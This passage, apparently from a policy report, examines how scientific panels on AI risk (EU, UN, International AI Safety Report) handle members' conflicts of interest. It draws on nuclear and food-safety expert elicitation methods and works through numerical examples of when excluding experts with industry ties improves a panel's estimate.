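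If LawZero ever placed an AI system on the European market, it might count as a provider under the EU's rules, and its co-president might then have to leave the EU's panel. An Apollo Research employee would not face this problem, although Apollo's business depends more directly on the labs.

#### Whether overlap is a fault

Some overlap between the panels was intended. Before the UN panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommended coordinating a UN report on AI risks with the independent international one, possibly through shared advisers, experts or staff. The UN would benefit from the independent report's technical depth, and the independent report would gain political legitimacy. Carnegie also warned that linking the two too closely could slow the independent report and make the UN process less inclusive.

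Sharing a leader also makes agreement between the reports weaker evidence. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report both summarise existing research, and if one person leads both, the same judgments about which studies matter may appear in each. The overlap with the EU panel is less important, since Bengio is one of its 60 members. But that panel also held a special meeting on incidents of loss of control on 9 October, less than three weeks after the UN brief. If it reached similar conclusions, governments should not treat them as completely independent confirmation.

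Kahl's solution is modest and would require no new authority. Each institution should consider an expert's other roles when they affect the job it is giving that person, and shouldn't assume another body has already done so. Its declaration form could ask about other official appointments and about grants from programmes the expert advises, and it could check the answers against public announcements. It might still appoint the same person, but with a co-chair or reviewer who has no part in the other reports.

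### The three bodies compared

For the International AI Safety Report, the table covers the published summary of its procedures and what Kahl reports about the chair's role.

| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Define** | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence | Financial, professional and personal interests may be conflicts; only a job in the UN system automatically disqualifies | No definition in the summary |
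| **Declare** | With the application and after any change; public | At nomination and while serving; no declarations in the first report | No mention in the summary |
| **Decide** | AI Office and Joint Research Centre manage conflicts; Commission considers them when assigning tasks | UN assessed declarations and agreed recusals where necessary, according to Kahl; no committee in the resolution | No procedure for conflicts in the summary; chair chooses the writers |
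| **Balance** | Disciplines, nationality and gender | Disciplines, regions and gender; at most two members per nationality or affiliation | Diverse expertise; government nominees advise; dissent can be noted |
| **Enforce** | AI Office can dismiss members; reserve list for replacements | No penalty in the resolution | No penalty in the summary |

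## Handling interests in panels that estimate probabilities of AI harm

An elicitation panel collects numerical estimates from experts, so it can handle interests in ways that a committee writing a joint text can't. Its organisers can calculate how much each member changed the result. They can also publish the estimates of experts with ties to AI companies separately instead of excluding those experts. Nuclear and food safety regulators have used structured methods to collect expert judgments for years, and their rules on interests differ more than their methods do.

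### Measuring one member's effect

Suppose 20 experts estimate the probability of some harm. One answers 58 percent and the other 19 average 18 percent, so the overall average is 20 percent, and that one expert raised it by 2 points. Nobody can do the same calculation for a paragraph that 20 people wrote together.

The calculation covers only the member's own answer so, as with the FDA votes, it can't undo any influence the member had on colleagues. An elicitation panel can partly address this by recording everyone's private answers before and after the discussion. Comparing them shows whether the panel generally moved towards one member's position, although such a move may only mean that the member had a good argument.

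How the organisers combine the answers can matter as much as who gives them. Suppose 12 experts answer 1 percent and eight answer 10 percent. The average is 4.6 percent and the median is 1 percent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives 2.6 percent. If the eight are the experts with ties, choosing the median removes their influence without excluding anyone. A panel should therefore choose its method before it sees any answers.

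### Proponents and evaluators in earthquake studies

The owner of a nuclear power plant needs to know how often an earthquake will shake the site beyond a given strength. Strong earthquakes are rare, and experts interpret the limited evidence differently. In 1997 the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) proposed a procedure for turning their judgments into probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its current guidelines for the procedure in 2018. They define four levels of study, and the commission describes a level 3 study roughly as follows.

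1. The sponsor, which pays for the study, appoints a project manager. The manager and the technical leaders recruit the other participants and give each of them a defined role.
2. At the first workshop, "resource experts" present data and explain its limitations, without recommending how to use it.
3. At the second workshop, "proponent experts" argue for particular models, and a team of evaluators challenges them.
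4. The evaluators decide which models are defensible and give each one a weight. The proponents have no part in this.
5. At the third workshop, the evaluators defend their preliminary weights before a panel of peer reviewers, and then revise them.
6. The peer reviewers, who have followed the study from the start, write a letter stating whether the team kept to the procedure and justified its decisions.

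The procedure assumes that people who have built a theory will defend it, and it uses their commitment instead of suppressing it. An evaluator can act as a proponent of their own model for one session if everyone present knows and the evaluator returns to impartiality afterward. The NRC reports that some experts in this position have revealed weaknesses in their models or proposed that the team reject them. An evaluator who repeatedly shows partiality and doesn't change must leave the team. Conflicts of interest don't necessarily disqualify participants, but the NRC recommends documenting them.

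Another precaution is meant to keep experts from steering their estimates towards a result they want. A sponsor may already have chosen a reactor design that can withstand only a certain amount of shaking, which could tempt evaluators to keep their estimate below that level. The NRC therefore suggests showing early results only relative to a reference case, so that evaluators can see which assumptions matter without seeing the predicted strength of shaking. An AI panel could similarly ask members for the probability of each step towards a harm, and calculate the overall probability only after they have settled their answers.

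In an AI version of the procedure, a lab researcher might argue that the lab's safeguards will hold, and an author who expects a catastrophe might argue that they will fail. Neither would contribute a probability to the panel's estimate. These proponents would resemble the invited specialists at the cancer agency IARC, except that they would openly take sides. The panel would still need evaluators who understand the arguments well enough to challenge them, and the most knowledgeable candidates may have ties themselves.

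The procedure's weakest point is that the sponsor's project manager chooses the chair of the peer review panel and helps to choose its other members. If a frontier lab sponsored a study of its own models on these terms, someone the lab had appointed would choose the reviewers. An AI panel would need a separate body to appoint the reviewers.

In 2024 the NRC issued broader advice for its staff, *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*. It uses the same names for the roles, but the proponents give the probabilities themselves and a separate team combines them. It is also stricter about ties. Employees of companies that hold or seek a licence, and experts who receive substantive support from such companies, should not take part unless their knowledge is unique in the field. The stricter rule makes sense because a proponent's interest does more harm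 when the proponent also gives the probabilities.

### Company experts in food safety

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) covers questions for which the authority lacks data. It divides the work among three groups. A working group defines the problem, a steering group chooses the method and the experts, and an elicitation group, usually one or two people with some administrative help, deals with the experts and collects their judgments.

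The guidance follows an invented example throughout. Inspectors have found bacteria in a food at the EU border, and EFSA wants to know how many bacteria there will be when the food reaches a processor or distributor. Two of the four experts work for companies, one as a scheduler at a transport firm and the other as an inspector at a food processor. They know how companies store and move the food, which a university microbiologist may not. The steering group finds such people by writing to importers and trade associations, and asks the experts it finds to suggest others, including people known to hold opposing views.

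EFSA manages interests mostly through the elicitation group, which puts the questions to the experts. The group should be neutral on the question and, in disputed cases, independent of all the parties. It can ask experts about conflicts of interest when it invites them. The guidance warns that elicitation can't resolve hidden conflicts, and it tells the steering group to reconsider its choice of experts if such conflicts might lead to "strategic answers".

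Some well-meaning experts also give a higher estimate than they believe because they think it is safer to overstate a risk. EFSA advises organisers to tell experts that it will allow for caution elsewhere in the assessment, since adding caution twice would make the result too pessimistic. Organisers of AI panels should do the same. Otherwise, a safety researcher may add a margin for caution while a lab employee does not, and readers will mistake the difference for a disagreement about the evidence.

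EFSA (2025) sets separate rules for the interests of people who work with the agency. It asks them to declare current activities and those of the past five years, and treats any interest that may compromise a person's independence, or reasonably appear to, as a conflict. It also assesses how much a person depends financially on an interest. Seats on scientific advisory bodies, for example, count as consultancy if they bring in more than 5 percent of a person's annual earnings and as employment above 25 percent. For research projects, experts state whether private money made up more than a quarter of the relevant budget over the previous two years. An AI panel could use similar thresholds to distinguish a professor with one small grant from a professor whose laboratory depends on company money.

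The rules also define "hearing experts", who contribute to EFSA's work without a role in its decisions. A company employee who only supplies an estimate seems to fit that description, even though their answer determines a quarter of the result if the organisers average four experts' answers with equal weight. A panel that produces numerical estimates therefore has to treat supplying an estimate as a form of voting.

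### Weighting experts by their scores

Organisers can also give more weight to experts who have shown good judgment. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for doing this, which EFSA includes in its guidance.

1. The organisers collect "seed" questions, whose answers they know or will soon learn but the experts don't. EFSA wants at least ten for each discipline.
2. For every question, each expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5 percent chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50 percent chance that it is below the middle value and a 95 percent chance that it is below the high value.
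3. The organisers count how many true answers fell into each of the four intervals. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the expected shares are 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent.
4. A statistical test gives the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much. This is the calibration score.
5. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise do well by giving very wide ones.
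6. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration is below a chosen limit get no weight.

The test statistic is 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the expert's observed share of answers in an interval and *p* is the expected share. It roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose all ten true answers fall within expert A's ranges, five above A's middle estimates and five below. The statistic is then 2.1, which gives a calibration score of about 0.55. Expert B is overconfident, and six of the ten answers fall outside B's ranges, three at each end. B's statistic is 15, which gives a score of about 0.002. Even if B's score for narrow ranges is three times as high as A's, A gets about 99 percent of the weight.

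EFSA described some evidence that these weights work better than equal ones when suitable seed questions exist. The NRC was more doubtful in its 2024 guidance, which quotes earlier reviews that found simple averages often do about as well as complicated schemes.

The method has a more specific weakness when panel members have interests at stake, because its scoring encourages honest answers only to questions that the organisers will score. A lab employee has no reason to shade an answer about last year's benchmark results, and may earn a high weight that way, but may have a strong reason to shade an answer about the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody will be able to score for decades. If A in the example is that employee, someone with a conflict of interest determines almost the whole result.

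Organisers could reduce this problem by including seed questions whose answers matter to the labs, such as how many serious incidents a set of models will cause in a year. If experts with ties to the labs consistently guessed too low on those questions but not on neutral ones, the organisers would have direct evidence of a shift in their estimates. They could also cap the weight given to any one expert.

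### Named experts and anonymous answers

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that runs some of the best-known panels on AI, reports subject experts' answers separately from those of "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in predicting events. In the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

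This comparison groups people by expertise, so it doesn't show whether experts with ties to AI companies answer differently from other experts. AI elicitation panels appear to have no common standard for what they publish about members' ties. Listing only members' job titles would leave out shares, grants and free access to models.

Panels have good reasons to keep answers anonymous. In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire in several rounds and see each other's answers between rounds without names, so that a famous member has less influence. EFSA also anonymizes the experts' reasons in its final documentation. AI researchers may need this protection more than most experts, because someone who works at a lab, or who once promised not to criticize it, might give a lower probability of harm if the lab could trace the answer to them.

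The NRC takes the opposite view. Its 2024 guidance says the final report should name the experts and document what each contributed, because users need to know where a judgment came from and experts should stand behind their views.

A panel can publish its members' names and ties in one list and their answers, without names, in another. Readers can still match an answer to a member if the second list describes ties too precisely. If only one member works for an AI lab, a line reading "lab employee, 2 percent" reveals that member's answer. Published averages can also reveal an answer. If the average is 20 percent for all 20 members and 18 percent without a certain member, a reader can calculate that the member answered 20 × 20 − 19 × 18 = 58 percent.

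Publishing each member's effect on the result therefore reveals each member's answer. As a compromise, someone outside the panel could hold the key that connects the two lists, check individual effects in private, and publish results only for groups of, say, five or more.

### When exclusion improves the estimate

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Twenty experts estimate the probability of a harm, and eight of them have ties to AI companies. The organisers take a simple average. Individual answers have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.2, because they read the same papers and may make the same mistakes. The experts without ties are right on average, so their errors would cancel out over many such panels. The experts with ties have no special knowledge, and their ties shift all their answers by *d* points in the same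 direction.

With everyone included, eight of the 20 answers shift by *d*, so the average shifts by 8*d*/20, or 0.4*d*. The variance of an average of *n* correlated answers is σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*), the formula used earlier for committees that share errors. Here it gives

- 225 × (0.2 + 0.8/20) = 54 for all 20 experts
- 225 × (0.2 + 0.8/12) = 60 for the 12 untied experts.

Mean squared error, a standard measure of accuracy, is the variance plus the square of the bias. It is 54 + 0.16*d*² with everyone included and 60 without the tied experts. Excluding them gives the better estimate when 0.16*d*² is more than 6, or when *d* is more than about 6.1 points.

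The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Exclusion pays if the shift exceeds |
|---|---|
| **As above** | 6.1 points |
| **No correlation between errors** | 6.8 |
| **Correlation of 0.5** | 4.8 |
| **Standard deviation of 30 points** | 12.2 |
| **16 of the 20 experts are tied** | 7.5 |
| **Tied experts' individual errors have half the variance** | 7.0 |
| **Tied experts don't share the common error** | 14.7 |
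| **Five tied experts shift one way and three the other** | 24.5 |
| **Untied experts are off by 5 points in the same direction as the shift** | 1.4 |
| **Untied experts are off by 5 points in the opposite direction** | 26.4 |

The number of experts with ties matters little. Even when only four of the 20 have no ties, those four alone give a better estimate than the full panel if the shift exceeds 7.5 points, because averaging more estimates doesn't reduce the error they share.

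Special knowledge matters much more, but only if it corrects an error that the other experts share. In the sixth row, tied experts make smaller individual errors because they are more careful or better informed, and the threshold hardly moves. In the seventh, they have seen something, such as unpublished test results, that lets them avoid a mistake all the others make, and the threshold more than doubles. The case for including lab employees is therefore strongest when they know facts that outsiders don't, and weak when they are just very good researchers.

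The last three rows depend on the direction in which interests shift experts' estimates, which a panel can't easily know. Ties to AI companies can push estimates up or down, and safety researchers have incentives of their own. Shifts in opposite directions partly cancel, and if experts without ties are wrong on average, experts with ties whose estimates err in the opposite direction can improve the result.

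Under the original assumptions, excluding the eight experts with ties risks a small loss of accuracy to avoid a larger one. If the ties have no effect, exclusion raises the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) only from 7.3 to 7.7 points. If the ties shift answers by 15 points, the typical error is 9.5 with the experts and 7.7 without them. But if the tied experts are free of the common error and the ties have no effect, exclusion raises the typical error from 5.0 to 7.7.

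#### Whether a panel can measure the shift

A panel could try to estimate *d* by comparing the two groups' answers. The common error cancels, leaving only individual errors, with a variance of 0.8 × 225 = 180. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √(180/8 + 180/12), or 6.1 points.

This number equals the threshold because, with *k* tied and *m* untied experts, both are σ√((1 − ρ)(*k* + *m*)/(*km*)). A shift just large enough to make exclusion worthwhile is therefore only as large as the random noise in the comparison. With a shift of that size, the panel would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in six. It would need to observe a gap of about 12 points to be fairly confident that the groups differed.

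A survey of 200 experts with the same share of ties could detect a gap of about 4 points, so large surveys are better than small expert panels for studying the effect of ties. Even in a large survey, a gap could reflect selection rather than influence, as with the FDA votes.

Organisers can also reduce the tied group's weight without excluding anyone. When the shift *d* is 6.1 points, including all the experts and excluding the eight tied experts both give a mean squared error of 60. Cutting the tied group's share of the average from 40 to 20 percent lowers the error to 57. The gain is small and the best share depends on *d*, so this is a reasonable compromise when a panel can't choose between including and excluding the tied experts, but not a precise correction.

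The example also assumes answers well away from zero. For a harm that most experts put at 1 percent or less, shifts of several percentage points make no sense, so a panel should do the same calculation with log odds. It should also train its members first, because an interest can easily influence an answer that the expert doesn't understand. In an NRC project on human error in nuclear plants, some experts who had to estimate very low probabilities said they had no idea what their numbers meant. Training on such probabilities made their estimates more consistent.

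### The Oxford proposal

Before the UN created its AI panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), researchers at Oxford University's AI governance initiative, recommended a core committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. The committee would write the annual report and appoint four working groups of 15 to 20 outside experts each, which its members would chair. Each working group could include at most three experts with ties to industry or civil society.

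The core committee would be less separate from industry than it sounds. A footnote excludes people who currently work for a government or the private sector, or who earn significant amounts from either as consultants. It explicitly admits former employees and doesn't mention shares or research grants. The rule would apparently keep a statistician at an insurance company off the committee but admit a researcher who left a frontier lab last month and kept shares in it.

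The limit would work as intended in the working groups. If three of 20 members have ties and their answers shift by 10 points, the group's average moves by 1.5 points, compared with 4 points if eight of the 20 have ties. With three such members in a group of 15, the same shift moves the average by 2 points. But experts tied to companies and those tied to advocacy groups would compete for the same three seats, and lab employees could take all of them.

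A low limit on tied members has a drawback specific to numerical panels. With three tied and 17 untied members, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages rises to 8.4 points. The tied members would have little influence on the panel's average, but readers would have almost no chance of finding out whether they answered differently. Three people are also too few for a panel to publish their average without nearly revealing their individual answers.

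The larger problem is that Morse and colleagues limit the number of tied experts but not what they do. The three would collect evidence and help draft text like any other member. One of them could be the only member who had worked with the newest models, and could then influence everyone's estimate. The earthquake procedure handles this better because it lets such a person argue at length but has others set the weights.

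The UN adopted neither a core of members without ties nor a limit on the number of members with them. If its panel starts publishing probabilities, it could still combine the two approaches. Members without ties would write the questions, choose the method of averaging and draft the conclusions. Tied members would present evidence and answer challenges, and could also give estimates that the panel reported separately from its main result. The panel would then not need to limit tied members to three, because their number wouldn't affect that result.

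### Results with and without tied experts

If a panel reports its average estimate both with and without the experts who have ties, it doesn't have to decide in advance whether those ties bias them. Suppose all 20 experts average 22 percent and the 12 without ties average 26 percent. The eight with ties must then average 16 percent. Readers who distrust those eight can use the 26 percent figure, and everyone can see that excluding them raises the estimate by 4 percentage points.

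The gap between the groups is 10 points, but its 95 percent range runs from about −2 to 22. The panel should publish this range with the gap. Otherwise, newspapers may report that industry experts play down the risk, or that the panel broadly agrees, when the data can't establish either.

If a panel publishes two results, a government that wants strict rules will also be tempted to quote the higher number, and a lab the lower one. The panel can reduce this temptation by stating beforehand which result is the main one, which ties put an expert in the tied group, and how it will treat experts who decline to declare their ties. The NRC's guidance asks for a similar check, in which teams report how much dissenting views would change the final result.

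The comparison becomes less useful as ties become more common. If 18 of 20 experts have ties, the standard error of the difference is 10 points, and the "untied" result is the opinion of two people. Such a panel would learn more by comparing different kinds of tie. It could compare the estimates of employees and shareholders with those of professors who have unrestricted grants, or compare people tied to one lab with people tied to its competitors. If those groups broadly agree, a bias towards one company is a less likely explanation for the result. These comparisons would not reveal a bias that the whole industry shares. To look for that, the panel would have to consult forecasters or risk specialists from outside the field, who know less about AI but have no stake in it.
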